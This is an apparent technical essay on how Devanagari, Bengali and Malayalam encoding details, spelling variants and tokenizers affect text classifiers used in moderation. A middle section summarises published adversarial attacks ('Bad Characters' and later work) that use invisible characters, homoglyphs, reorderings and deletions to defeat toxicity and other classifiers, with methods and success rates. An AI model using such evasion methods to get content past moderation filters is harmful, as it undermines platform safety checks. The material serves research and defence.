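Eyelash ra is a small curved stroke that Marathi uses for ra before certain consonants. It distinguishes दऱ्या ("valleys") from दर्या ("sea"), which has the ordinary hook. The Unicode Consortium's rules produce the eyelash from ऱ followed by a virama. For compatibility with version 2.0 of the standard, they also produce it from र followed by a virama and a zero-width joiner. The two encodings are not canonically equivalent. If a program deletes the joiner from the second encoding, the word for "valleys" becomes the word for "sea".

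A chillu is a Malayalam letter for a consonant with no vowel after it. Before Unicode 5.1 gave these letters their own code points, writers encoded the five common ones with a virama and a joiner. Deleting the joiner from the old encoding of അവൻ ("he") leaves അവന് ("to him"). The Unicode Consortium warns that software has to handle both encodings because older text still contains the old one.

Bengali khanda ta is a form of t without a vowel, as in উৎসব ("festival"). Before version 4.1, Unicode recommended encoding it as ত followed by a virama and a zero-width joiner. New text should use U+09CE, but the older sequence may still appear.

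A program could convert these older sequences to the newer code points before deleting the remaining joiners. That works for most of the cases above, but in Malayalam the sequence of na, virama, joiner and the letter റ has stood for two written forms, one stacked and one side by side. The Unicode Consortium advises treating it as the stacked form only if the text is known not to use it for the side-by-side form.

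Braj Bhasha, a language related to Hindi, distinguishes a ya with a hook above it from a full ra followed by a reduced ya. Writers produce the second form by putting a joiner between the ra and the virama, and the standard offers no alternative without a joiner. A cleaning step that suits Hindi can damage Marathi and Braj Bhasha text, and checking a post's script will not prevent this because all three languages use Devanagari.

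### What the security and domain-name rules cover

Unicode has a separate standard, UTS #39, for text that looks deceptively similar. The latest version, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Hadley and Pournader, 2026), provides ways to detect possible security problems. Much of it concerns identifiers, short names such as usernames and domain names, where one lookalike is enough to impersonate somebody.

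The standard's main test converts each string into a "skeleton". Roughly, a program decomposes the string, drops characters that are normally invisible, and replaces each remaining character with an agreed representative of its shape. If s(x) is the skeleton of x, then

x and y are confusable if s(x) = s(y)

The replacements come from a data file that maps about 6,565 characters to their visual equivalents, according to paultendo's personal blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The post's main example is the Cyrillic letter а, which the file maps to the Latin a. The file also links आ to अ plus a vowel sign, so the skeleton test can catch at least some Indic lookalikes.

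A skeleton is useful only for comparison. The documentation for a Perl version of the test, on the software site MetaCPAN, warns against displaying, storing or transmitting one. Skeletons are also a poor substitute for posts as input to a classifier, because some different real words have the same skeleton and the text would be unlike the classifier's training data.

The standard also has a check for names that mix scripts, such as a Latin word with one Cyrillic letter. This check does little to catch the cases here, because अ and the long a sign both belong to Devanagari.

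Domain names have stricter rules about joiners. A registry can accept a joiner or non-joiner in an Indic name only directly after a virama. This still permits त्न both with and without a joiner, because the joiner follows the virama. Rules based on aksharas, such as ICANN's for Hindi, can also require a consonant before each vowel sign, which excludes अ followed by a long a sign.

The Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) expanded the standard's section on domain names to discuss a security profile from ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body.

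None of this applies automatically to an ordinary post. A registry can reject a strange name and the applicant can choose another, but a platform can hardly demand that people respell every sentence, so moderators have to work with whatever people type.

### The "Bad Characters" study and later attacks

Spammers and fraudsters used invisible characters before machine-learning researchers took much interest in them. *Fall of Giants* (2021), an early study of the subject, describes a 2018 phishing method that put zero-width characters inside malicious web addresses to get past Microsoft's email security. It also identifies 24 such characters that could disrupt language software.

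A few months later, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, turned the idea into a general method with four classes of change.

| Class | What the attacker does | Code points inserted or replaced per change |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | inserts a zero width space, joiner or non-joiner | 1 |
| Homoglyphs | replaces a character with a similar-looking one | 1 |
| Reorderings | stores characters in a different order and adds controls that restore the displayed order | 10 |
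| Deletions | inserts a character followed by a backspace | 2 |

The researchers used a black-box attack. For each sentence, a search program started with 32 random sets of changes, combined the more successful ones for up to ten rounds, and kept the best. They allowed between zero and five changes per sentence and tested eight systems, including commercial ones from Google and Microsoft.

All eight were vulnerable. One change could significantly reduce a model's performance, and three could break most models. On 250 toxic sentences, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. In one example, deletions cut the toxicity score of an insult from 96.8% to 8.2%.

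An attacker who sees only a model's label, as an ordinary platform user would, can do almost as well as one who also sees its scores. In another experiment, a model classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the attackers tried to force a label of their choice. With five changes, they succeeded up to 80.0% of the time when they could see the scores, and 79.6% when they saw only the label. About a third of attempts would have succeeded with no changes, because the chosen label was sometimes already correct.

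Invisible characters were the weakest of the four classes and had no effect on the toxicity classifier or on models that identified names or emotions. Boucher and colleagues suggest that those models' training data included such characters or, more probably for the toxicity classifier, that the tokenizer ignored them. Ignoring joiners is a good defence for an English model, but a Marathi model that ignored them could not distinguish the joiner spelling of "valleys" from "sea".

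Boucher and colleagues tested no Indic script. Their data were in English, apart from the French side of the translation task. This is a pity, because one of their examples of possible harm is a government that incites violence in a language the platform's staff cannot read. Their homoglyph attack also replaced one character with one other, so it did not cover a pair such as आ and अ plus a vowel sign. The study shows that hidden changes to encoding can defeat classifiers, but its percentages may not hold for Hindi or Bengali.

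Later work extended the method to other systems. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used it against software that checks claims against evidence, and found that the search often altered the names and main verbs a claim depended on. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues manipulated Google and Bing results by changing how text was encoded. Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), adds attacks on source code, in which a program can look harmless to a human reviewer but do something else when it runs. TextAttack, a software library for testing language models, includes the original attack as a ready-made recipe.

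Hidden characters also have to reach the reader unchanged. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested this by sending altered texts over SMS and its newer replacement, RCS. The invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

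## Visible changes to vowel signs, conjuncts and nukta dots

The Hindi words दिन (din, "day") and दीन (dīn, "poor") differ by one code point. The first has the sign for short i (U+093F) and the second has the sign for long i (U+0940). Any reader of Hindi can see the difference, and normalisation changes neither word. Changes like this need no invisible characters or unusual fonts, and people often make them by accident.

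Depending on the word, the same edit can produce a misspelling, an accepted alternative spelling or a different word. A program that makes the edit without consulting a dictionary cannot distinguish these outcomes.

Spelling researchers usually classify errors as deletions, insertions, substitutions and transpositions of characters. *Nature of Malayalam spelling mistakes* says this classification may not be accurate for Malayalam. It also suits Devanagari and Bengali poorly. For example, deleting a vowel sign and deleting a virama both remove one code point, but only deleting the virama breaks up a conjunct.

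### Vowel signs

Swapping a short vowel sign for its long partner, or the reverse, replaces one code point. The pairs in Hindi are ि and ी for i, and ु and ू for u. Bhide, Perfetti and colleagues (2021), in *Spelling Challenges in Hindi*, cite a child who misspelled पुलिस ("police") as पुलीस and पूजा ("prayer") as पुजा. The swap can also produce another word, as with दिन and दीन, or सुना ("heard") and सूना ("deserted"). The tutoring company Superprof warns learners about both pairs. Hindi writers use both दुकान and दूकान for "shop", so the swap makes no difference there.

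Mistakes in vowel length are especially easy to make at the end of a word. Bhide and colleagues point out that Hindi speakers pronounce long and short vowels identically there, except in careful, educated speech, so someone who writes हिन्दि for हिन्दी may be writing what they hear.

Bengali speakers no longer distinguish short and long i anywhere in a word. দিন and দীন mean "day" and "poor", as in Hindi, but they sound the same. Spelling conventions have also changed. Older books have গাড়ী for "car", but the preferred spelling is now গাড়ি. Some swaps therefore only make a Bengali text look old-fashioned, while others are mistakes, such as করেনী for করেনি ("did not do"). That example comes from *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2024), which attacked classifiers in 12 Indian languages with changes based on sound and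 appearance.

A writer can also replace a vowel sign with the sign for a different vowel. में ("in") and मैं ("I"), two of the most common words in Hindi, differ by one small stroke. The first has the sign for e (U+0947) and the second has the sign for ai (U+0948). Miśra gives a less obvious case, ने typed as नॆ, which contains a Devanagari sign for short e (U+0946) that Hindi does not use.

Deleting a vowel sign brings back the consonant's built-in vowel. काम ("work") becomes कम ("less"), and Bengali কাল ("yesterday" or "tomorrow") becomes কল ("tap"). At the end of a Hindi word the returning vowel is normally silent, so पानी (pānī, "water") becomes पान (pān, "betel leaf"). Many deletions leave a non-word, such as कताब for किताब ("book").

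Final vowel signs also mark much of Hindi grammar. For example, करता (masculine singular), करते (masculine plural) and करती (feminine) are forms of the verb "do". Changing the last sign usually gives a correctly spelled word in the wrong form, so a spelling checker that checks each word separately will accept it.

Repeating a sign stretches the vowel, as in क्यााा for क्या ("what"), which has two extra copies of U+093E. Bengali writers can do the same, typing নাাা for না ("no"). Miśra notes that many authors instead add the avagraha (ऽ, U+093D) where copies of a sign would pile up on top of each other, as in बड़ेऽऽऽ ("biiig"). The rules that the Bureau of Indian Standards drafted for Hindi in 2025 allow repeated avagrahas but not repeated vowel signs, so a program that enforced them would accept बड़ेऽऽऽ and reject क्यााा, although both spellings stretch a vowel.

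### Conjuncts

The Hindi word for "sign" or "mark" is चिह्न, with h before n. Many people pronounce the n first, and they often write चिन्ह accordingly. The two consonants trade places around the virama:

- चिह्न: U+091A U+093F **U+0939 U+094D U+0928**
- चिन्ह: U+091A U+093F **U+0928 U+094D U+0939**

Bengali has the same word, চিহ্ন, and the same possible swap, চিন্হ. The standard spelling in both languages puts h before n, so the swapped form is an error, though a very familiar one in Hindi.

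Ghosh and colleagues included this swap in their attacks because learners struggle to identify the order of the consonants in a conjunct. That explanation is reasonable for conjuncts containing र, which changes shape and position. Swapping the consonants of चक्र ("wheel") gives चर्क, which replaces the small stroke at the bottom with a hook at the top. The explanation is less convincing for the spelling चिन्ह, which follows the pronunciation. A program that swaps the consonants in every conjunct will also turn शक्ति ("power") into शत्कि, which doesn't match the word's pronunciation.

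Deleting the virama splits a conjunct into separate letters. हिन्दी becomes हिनदी, which has five code points instead of six and three aksharas instead of two. The first consonant regains its built-in vowel in writing, but Hindi speakers normally drop that vowel in this position, so the word sounds much the same. Perhaps for this reason, some Hindi words have two accepted spellings, one with a conjunct and one without, such as गर्मी and गरमी ("heat") or बर्तन and बरतन ("cooking pot"). Deleting the virama from कर्म ("deed") gives करम, which can also be a separate word meaning "kindness".

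Bengali has a few accepted pairs too, such as পর্দা and পরদা ("curtain"). But Bengali speakers keep the built-in vowel more often than Hindi speakers, so splitting the conjunct in রক্ত (rokto, "blood") to give রকত is likely to add a syllable.

It is also possible to move the virama. In बर्तन it comes after the र and joins र to त. If it comes one letter later, it joins त to न, and the word becomes बरत्न:

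- बर्तन: U+092C U+0930 **U+094D** U+0924 U+0928
- बरत्न: U+092C U+0930 U+0924 **U+094D** U+0928

This looks like an unlikely mistake, but the children that Bhide and colleagues studied made it often. Both spellings lead to the pronunciation bartan.

Finally, a writer can make the virama visible by putting a zero width non-joiner (U+200C) after it. द्वारा ("by") then appears as द्‌वारा, with a full द, a stroke under it, and a separate व. The consonants and the sound stay the same. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Devanāgarī Script Behaviour for Hindi* (2024), another draft standard, software also shows a visible virama when a font has neither the joined shape nor a half form, so readers see this form even without the non-joiner.

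Hindi already accepts several shapes for the same conjunct, so a change in appearance matters less than it otherwise would. The Central Hindi Directorate, the government body that sets spelling norms, prefers consonants side by side, while Marathi and Nepali printers tend to stack them. The Directorate recommends the side-by-side form for द्व. Because द has no half form, this requires a visible virama, so the forced form of द्वारा is close to what the Directorate recommends. The same edit looks odd in हिन्‌दी, because readers expect a half न. The Bureau of Indian Standards reports that reputable Hindi publishers print शक्ति both ways.

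### The dot that replaces a half letter

The spellings हिन्दी and हिंदी are an example of a regular rule. Hindi writers can replace a half nasal consonant with an anusvara, the dot above the line, if the next consonant belongs to the same class. The classes group consonants by where in the mouth they are formed.

| Next consonant | With a half nasal | With an anusvara | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
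| क, ख, ग, घ | गङ्गा | गंगा | Ganges |
| च, छ, ज, झ | चञ्चल | चंचल | restless |
| ट, ठ, ड, ढ | ठण्डा | ठंडा | cold |
| त, थ, द, ध | हिन्दी | हिंदी | Hindi |
| प, फ, ब, भ | लम्बा | लंबा | long |

Each change replaces two code points, the nasal letter and its virama, with U+0902. Some of the spellings on the left look old-fashioned, but none is wrong. Because the rule is regular, search software can apply it in both directions. Miśra shows a search on iOS 18 in which इंद्र finds इन्द्र (the god Indra).

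The rule applies only before consonants in the table. In अन्य ("other"), the consonant after the half न is य, which belongs to none of the five classes, so अंय is a mistake. Writing जंम for जन्म ("birth") is also a mistake, because speakers make न at the teeth and म with the lips, so they belong to different classes.

Bengali writers follow a narrower rule. They accept both সঙ্গীত and সংগীত ("music"), where the next consonant is গ, but they do not accept হিংদি for হিন্দি, where it is দ. A Bengali anusvara sounds like the "ng" in "sing", so হিংদি would read as "hingdi". A programmer who applies the Devanagari rule to Bengali by adding 128 to each code point will therefore turn some variants that are accepted in Devanagari into Bengali misspellings.

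Many Hindi writers use an anusvara where the traditional spelling has a chandrabindu, the crescent with a dot. Few people object to चांद for चाँद ("moon"). The substitution occasionally changes the meaning, as when हँस ("laugh") becomes हंस ("swan").

### Nukta dots

Dropping a nukta is easy to confuse with re-encoding one, but only dropping it changes the text under Unicode's rules. Dropping the nukta from the ज़ in ज़रूर ("certainly") leaves only U+091C, so the word becomes जरूर, and no form of normalisation puts the dot back.

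How much a missing dot matters depends on the letter. The Bureau of Indian Standards treats क़, ख़, ग़, ज़ and फ़ as borrowed characters. Many Hindi writers omit their dots, and जरूर is common in print. Some speakers also drop the distinction: in *A Systematic Exploration of Linguistic Phenomena in Spoken Hindi*, Ranjan, Ranjan and Rajkumar (2024) found speakers in radio broadcasts replacing z with j. But the dot does distinguish a few words: राज़ means "secret" and राज means "rule", while ख़ुदा means "God" and खुदा means "dug".

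The nukta in ड़ and ढ़ marks a flapped sound in everyday Hindi words, and leaving it out is normally an error, as in सडक for सड़क ("road"). But Marathi does not use the nukta, so dropping it from Hindi घोड़ा ("horse") gives घोडा, the ordinary Marathi spelling of the same word.

In Bengali, গাডি for গাড়ি ("car") is likewise an error. Bengali writers probably confuse ড় with র more often than they leave out the dot, since many speakers pronounce the two letters alike. Swapping them often produces another real word, as with পড়া ("to read") and পরা ("to wear"). A rule that only adds and removes dots would miss these swaps.

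র (ra) looks like ব (ba) with a nukta, but Unicode encodes it as the single code point U+09B0, with no decomposition, so a program that deletes every Bengali nukta leaves র unchanged. To remove the dot, the program has to replace U+09B0 with U+09AC (ব), which turns রাত ("night") into বাত ("rheumatism"). Ghosh and colleagues list র and ব among their similar-looking Bengali letters, along with ড and ড়, ঢ and ঢ়, and য and য়.

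People also add nuktas. A common overcorrection is फ़िर for फिर ("again"), which reflects how some speakers pronounce the word. Adding a nukta to ड changes English loans such as रोड ("road"), which becomes रोड़. The change is more noticeable at the start of a word, as in Hindi ड़ाक for डाक ("post") or Bengali ড়াক for ডাক, because neither ड़ nor ড় normally appears there.

Another error replaces ड़ with ङ, a rare letter whose dot sits to the right instead of underneath. Miśra attributes this to the letters' resemblance or to unfamiliarity with the keyboard. The stored text changes from U+0921 U+093C to U+0919, an unrelated consonant, although it looks as if the dot has moved.

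### Which errors do people actually make?

The counts come from quite different kinds of writing, and none of them measures exactly the changes above.

In a study by Ranjan and colleagues, four native speakers marked departures from standard written Hindi in 19,793 transcribed sentences from BBC radio, spoken by 168 people. They found 1,703 "symbol errors" (wrongly written Devanagari marks). The sentences averaged 33.39 words, so this is about one symbol error for every 390 words. Only mixing in words from another language was more common, with 6,980 cases.

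Misplaced chandrabindus were a common type of error, but the researchers don't break the total down further. They identify the sign as U+0981, which is the Bengali chandrabindu; the Devanagari one is U+0901. Either the transcripts contained a character from the wrong script or the paper contains an error. The researchers also cleaned the corpus before the annotators saw it and did not measure agreement between annotators, so the true error rate could be higher. Transcribers made these errors, and they were presumably more careful than someone typing a comment on a phone.

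Bhide and colleagues looked much more closely at individual mistakes, analysing a spelling game that 70 girls, mostly aged eight to ten, played at a private school in Bangalore. The girls were learning Hindi at school and did not speak it, or a closely related language, at home. In one task they heard a word and built it from aksharas on the screen, which included wrong choices that sounded or looked similar. In another they broke a conjunct into its parts.

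- For बर्तन, players chose ब, र and त्न at some point in 48 of 93 completed attempts. In 26 of these, they were the first three choices.
- For दर्द ("pain"), they chose र्द first in 33 of 108 attempts, although the word starts with a plain द.
- For the akshara र्षा, the researchers examined the 30 attempts that took the most taps. In 16, players began with ष, long a and र, putting the र last when it should come first.
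- For गणतन्त्र ("republic"), the most common way to split the conjunct was to choose न and त्र separately, which amounts to deleting a virama.

Players also chose long i where चिकित्सक ("doctor") needs short i. But words containing i or u did not take significantly more taps. The researchers suggest that a few players may have made most of the vowel-length mistakes. Words with aspirated consonants, such as the ध in सुगन्ध ("fragrance"), did take more taps.

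These percentages apply to unusually hard words, and players could not make a mistake, such as writing चिन्ह or dropping a nukta, unless the game offered it. Sound misled players far more than shape did. This pattern is probably more reliable than the percentages, and an earlier study of native speakers had also found it.

*HiLearners* (Behera and Saluja, 2025) counts 5,490 errors in 2,500 sentences by non-native speakers. It classifies 33 as spelling errors and 2,047, the largest category, as verb inflection errors. But Hindi writes much of its inflection in vowel signs, so the figure of 33 leaves out an unknown, and probably large, number of changed vowel signs. In one example, a sentence about schoolgirls singing, the learner used रहा था (masculine) where the grammar needs रही थीं (feminine plural). The vowel signs are wrong, but the mistake counts as one of verb agreement.

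Comparable counts for Bengali are scarce. Some researchers generate Bengali misspellings by program because collecting real ones by hand is slow, but the frequencies in such a dataset depend on the programmer's rules. Work on spelling correction does support the importance of sound. *A double metaphone encoding for Bangla and its application in spelling checker* describes a way to group Bengali words by pronunciation, on the grounds that counting edited characters alone will not produce reasonably accurate suggestions.

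### Are attacks built from common errors more realistic?

Ghosh and colleagues argue that most attacks on text are unlikely to occur in practice, whereas changes based on sound and appearance are "more prevalent in nature". Their sound-based changes swap short and long vowels, consonants made in the same place in the mouth, and the three letters for s and sh. Their appearance-based changes replace a letter with a similar-looking one or swap the consonants of a conjunct. Linguists helped design the lists of substitutions, but the researchers did not take frequencies from a corpus of real errors.

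The claim mostly holds for single edits. Children do confuse vowel length and aspirated consonants, and people do type ङ for ड़. Hindi has 11 vowel signs in the Bureau's draft, so a program that replaced short i with another sign at random would pick long i only one time in ten. The other nine times, it would usually produce a spelling few people would write.

The evidence is weaker for changes based on appearance. Players of the Hindi game rarely chose letters that merely looked similar. Ghosh and colleagues are instead considering errors by software that reads scanned or handwritten pages, and such software can confuse similar shapes. Such an attack may be realistic for a scanned document but much less so for a typed comment.

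The random edits were also more like the sound-based ones than their name suggests, because the program replaced consonants with other consonants and vowels with other vowels. Some of the random edits would have been the same as the sound-based ones.

Every edit in an attacked text can be plausible even though no careless writer would ever produce the combination. Let E(x) be the set of misspelled versions of a text x that people might plausibly write, and let p(x′) be the probability that the classifier gives x′ the correct label. Ordinary writers produce some members of E(x) often and others hardly ever, but an attacker looks for the member with the lowest p(x′), however rare it is.

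In the sound-based attack on Hindi sentiment classification, Ghosh and colleagues altered about 16% of the words, or roughly five in a 30-word text. The radio transcripts had one symbol error in about 390 words, a rate some 60 times lower. Social media posts surely contain more mistakes than radio transcripts, but only a very careless writer would make errors as often as the attack does.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. To measure how well a classifier handles ordinary misspellings, testers should sample errors at the rate people make them, because an attack will make the classifier look worse than it is. Realism is less important for a platform that expects deliberate evasion, since an abusive user can choose any change that readers will still understand. Common errors are still useful to that user because a moderator cannot easily tell them from honest mistakes.

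### Table of operations

The code points are for the Hindi examples, with each dotted letter stored as two code points. Each row gives the result for the example shown, and the same operation may have a different result in another word.

| Operation | Hindi example | Change in code points | Result in Hindi | Bengali example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap short and long vowel | दिन → दीन | U+093F → U+0940 | another word, "poor" | দিন → দীন, another word with the same sound |
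| Substitute a different vowel | में → मैं | U+0947 → U+0948 | another word, "I" | তেল → তৈল, a formal word for "oil" |
| Delete a vowel sign | काम → कम | remove U+093E | another word, "less" | কাল → কল, another word |
| Repeat a vowel sign | क्या → क्यााा | add U+093E twice | informal emphasis | না → নাাা, informal emphasis |
| Swap the consonants of a conjunct | चिह्न → चिन्ह | U+0939 U+094D U+0928 → U+0928 U+094D U+0939 | common error | চিহ্ন → চিন্হ, error |
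| Delete the virama | हिन्दी → हिनदी | remove U+094D | error with nearly the same sound | পর্দা → পরদা, accepted variant |
| Move the virama | बर्तन → बरत्न | U+094D moves one letter later | error with the same sound | |
| Force a visible virama | द्वारा → द्‌वारा | add U+200C after U+094D | same word, different look | রক্ত → রক্‌ত, same word |
| Replace a half nasal with an anusvara | हिन्दी → हिंदी | U+0928 U+094D → U+0902 | accepted variant | সঙ্গীত → সংগীত, accepted variant |
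| Drop a nukta from a borrowed letter | ज़रूर → जरूर | remove U+093C | widely used variant | |
| Drop a nukta from a flapped letter | सड़क → सडक | remove U+093C | error | গাড়ি → গাডি, error |
| Add a nukta | फिर → फ़िर | add U+093C | common error | ডাক → ড়াক, error |
| Replace a dotted letter with a similar one | सड़क → सङक | U+0921 U+093C → U+0919 | error | রাত → বাত, another word |

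## How a changed mark alters what the classifier receives

Replacing the final long i of हिन्दी with a short one changes one of its six code points. A program must convert the text into numbers before a classifier can process it. Depending on the program, the same edit can change two of the word's 18 bytes, split one token into four, or remove the whole word from the classifier's input.

### Counting words and letters

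The simplest classifiers count words. The developer fixes a vocabulary from the training data, and the program records how often each vocabulary word occurs in a post. The classifier then computes a score:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here cᵢ is the count of word i and wᵢ is a weight learned in training. If the vocabulary contains हिन्दी but not हिन्दि, changing the first to the second lowers the count of हिन्दी without raising any other. A missing virama or a re-encoded nukta has the same effect, because the program only checks whether two strings match. If the altered word is also in the vocabulary, as when काम ("work") becomes कम ("less"), the classifier adds the weight of the wrong word.

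Some classifiers count short runs of characters instead, so part of an altered word can still match. With runs of three code points:

| Change | Runs before | Runs after | Runs in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| हिन्दी → हिन्दि (vowel sign swapped) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| हिन्दी → हिनदी (virama deleted) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| बाढ़ → बाढ़ (ढ़ stored as two code points instead of one) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Changing the virama alters more of the classifier's input than changing the vowel sign, because the virama is in the middle of the word and belongs to three of the four runs. The re-encoded word looks the same to a reader but has no runs in common with the original.

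### Bytes

Other models read bytes, the units in which computers store text. The usual encoding, UTF-8, uses three bytes for every Devanagari code point. To work them out by hand, write the code point as 16 binary digits, cut these into groups of four, six and six, and put the groups into the template 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx. For न (U+0928):

- 16 digits: 0000100100101000
- in groups: 0000, 100100, 101000
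- in the template: 11100000 10100100 10101000
- in hexadecimal: E0 A4 A8

The whole of हिन्दी takes 18 bytes:

| ह | ि | न | ् | द | ी |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 A4 B9 | E0 A4 BF | E0 A4 A8 | E0 A5 8D | E0 A4 A6 | E0 A5 80 |

The same calculation gives the effect of each kind of edit.

| Edit | Bytes before | Bytes after |
|---|---|---|
| long i → short i | E0 A5 80 | E0 A4 BF |
| short u → long u | E0 A5 81 | E0 A5 82 |
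| delete a virama | E0 A5 8D | none |
| split ढ़ into letter and nukta | E0 A5 9D | E0 A4 A2 E0 A4 BC |

Swapping the short and long i signs changes two bytes, while swapping the short and long u signs changes only one. The i signs are U+093F and U+0940, and the second byte happens to increase between those two code points.

A byte-level model receives all of these changes, but it also receives the rest of the word intact. After the vowel swap, 16 of the 18 bytes in हिन्दी are unchanged.

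### Subword tokens

Most current language models use pieces of intermediate size, often chosen by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, and merges that pair into one token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

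Suppose a tokenizer has learned these five merges:

1. ह + ि → हि
2. द + ी → दी
3. न + ् → न्
4. न् + दी → न्दी
5. हि + न्दी → हिन्दी

The tokenizer turns हिन्दी into a single token. Without the virama, merge 3 cannot apply, so merges 4 and 5 can't either, and the result is हि, न, दी. With a short final i, merge 2 fails instead, and the result is हि, न्, द, ि. Neither result contains the original token, so what the model learned about that token no longer applies directly.

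Tokenizers often split Hindi words in odd places even when the text is unaltered. *MorphTok* (Brahma, Karthika and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of खुलता ("opens"), which BPE splits into खु and लता, a word for a climbing plant. In गोलार्ध ("hemisphere"), the pieces are गोल, ार् and ध, so the middle piece starts with a vowel sign separated from its consonant.

They also counted how often each model's tokenizer made a vowel sign a separate token in 1,024 Hindi sentences. The count was 12,330 for Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's general-purpose model, or about 12 per sentence. It was 2,157 for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 325 for Sarvam-1, a model made for Indian languages.

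*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured how much small edits disturb the output of five tokenizer families. At the same noise level, character edits changed the token sequence 6.2 to 9.8 times as much as word edits. Some of that gap may arise because each word contains several characters that could be altered. If the noise level is the share of characters or words altered, a 10% level affects about 41% of five-letter words with character edits, compared with 10% with word edits.

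### Missing scripts and missing joiners

When a tokenizer has no entry for a letter, some fall back on bytes and others insert a marker meaning "unknown". Pramod (2026), in *Efficiency Measured in English*, compared three tokenizers on 400 sentences per script. They come from TinyLlama, a small general-purpose model; mBERT, a multilingual model trained on 104 languages; and MuRIL, a Google model built for Indian languages.

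| Script | TinyLlama, tokens per word | mBERT, tokens per word | MuRIL, tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| Devanagari | 6.67 | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| Bengali | 9.59 | 3.74 | 1.45 |
| Odia | 18.02 | 1.10 | 1.59 |
| Kannada | 22.60 | 4.32 | 1.75 |

mBERT's figure for Odia looks like the best in the table apart from its meaning: 87.9% of those tokens are the unknown marker, roughly one for each word. TinyLlama has no Odia letters either, but it falls back on bytes, which make up 93.6% of its Odia tokens. As Pramod points out, bytes are expensive but preserve the text, while the unknown marker destroys it.

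Changing a vowel sign in an Odia word usually has no effect on mBERT, because it cannot represent the word and receives the same unknown-token marker before and after the edit. Ghosh and colleagues encountered this problem and reported no Odia results for mBERT.

Newer tokenizers can have the same gap. Shravan (*BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, 2026) found no Odia tokens in the 131,000-entry vocabulary shared by Mistral's Tekken and the Indian model Sarvam-m. A 37-character Odia sentence takes 99 tokens with that vocabulary and 21 with Shravan's own tokenizer, which adds 725 Odia tokens.

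Sometimes a model's vocabulary lacks only a few characters. mT5, a multilingual model with a vocabulary of about 250,000 pieces, has no entry for the zero width joiner or non-joiner. The omission affects Malayalam and Telugu, which use the non-joiner, and Marathi and Sinhala, which use the joiner. Gorman and Pinter attribute this finding to Kirov et al. (2024), *Context-aware Transliteration of Romanized South Asian Languages*, and presume that excessive cleaning removed both characters from the training data.

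ByT5, a related model that reads bytes, can represent a joiner as E2 80 8D. But Kirov et al. note that it was trained on the same data as mT5. If the joiners were already missing from that data, ByT5 can receive one without having learned what it does.

### Deleting "nonspacing marks"

Some programs strip accents before they tokenize, so that "café" and "cafe" match. The usual method decomposes the text and deletes every character in Unicode's category "Mark, nonspacing". According to Gorman and Pinter, the normalizers in Hugging Face's widely used tokenizers library do this. In that library's BERT normalizer, accent stripping follows the lowercase setting unless the developer sets it separately. Devanagari has no capital letters, so a developer could easily turn on lowercasing for Hindi and expect the text to stay the same.

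Unicode divides marks into nonspacing and spacing, roughly by whether they take up width of their own. In Devanagari, the virama, the nukta, the anusvara and the signs for u, e and ai are nonspacing. The signs for long a, i, o and au are spacing marks, so they remain when nonspacing marks are stripped.

| Original | After deletion | What the program deleted |
|---|---|---|
| हिन्दी | हिनदी | virama |
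| हिंदी | हिदी | anusvara |
| सड़क ("road") | सडक | nukta |
| सुना ("heard"), सूना ("deserted") | सना for both | u signs |
| में ("in"), मैं ("I") | म for both | e and ai signs, anusvara |
| दिन ("day"), दीन ("poor") | no change | nothing |

Deleting nonspacing marks turns the two correct spellings of "Hindi" into two different misspellings and reduces में and मैं to the same single letter. The effect also varies by script in ways that have little to do with reading. Bengali's sign for e is a spacing mark, so it is kept. In Tamil, கி (ki) keeps its short i, but கீ (kī) loses its long i and becomes க (ka).

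Stripping these marks cancels the effect of some attacks. For example, the classifier receives हिनदी whether or not an attacker has removed the virama from हिन्दी. Stripping does not undo a swap between the signs for short and long i.

Joiners are format characters, a different category, so this step leaves them in. Some cleaning routines also delete the broader group that contains format and control characters, which removes joiners too.

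### Patterns that cut words at their vowel signs

Many programs split text with a search pattern before counting words or merging tokens. The pattern usually defines what counts as a "word character", and how it splits Indic text depends on whether that definition includes marks.

In Python's standard regular-expression library, `\w` matches letters, digits and the underscore, but not vowel signs or the virama. The default word counter in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, keeps only runs of two or more `\w` characters. GPT-2's pattern keeps the marks but splits them from the letters.

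| Pattern | Result for हिन्दी |
|---|---|
| Python's `\w+` | ह, न, द |
| scikit-learn's default | nothing |
| GPT-2's pattern | ह, ि, न, ्, द, ी |
| a pattern that counts marks as part of a word | हिन्दी |

The default scikit-learn tokenizer drops both दिन and दीन, so swapping the vowel sign doesn't change the classifier's input. It also drops काम but keeps कम, which has two letters in a row, so deleting a vowel sign can add a word to that input.

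With the GPT-2 pattern, BPE cannot merge across the cuts, so हिन्दी takes at least six tokens however much Hindi the tokenizer was trained on. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of multilingual tokenizer design, compared this pattern with the one in Meta's Llama 4, which counts marks as part of a word. The Llama 4 pattern improved the ratio of tokens to words by 38–40% on Indic languages. Counting the marks is probably the main reason, though the two patterns also differ in other ways.

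### Tokenizers built around aksharas

Several groups have tried to stop tokenizers from separating marks from their letters. Brahma and colleagues proposed Constrained BPE, which attaches each vowel sign to the preceding character before any merging starts. Their examples treat the nukta and virama the same way, so पढ़ाई ("study") starts as प, ढ़ा, ई instead of five separate characters. Conjuncts still start out split, so कार्यालय ("office") begins as का, र्, या, ल, य, with र् separate from the या it joins.

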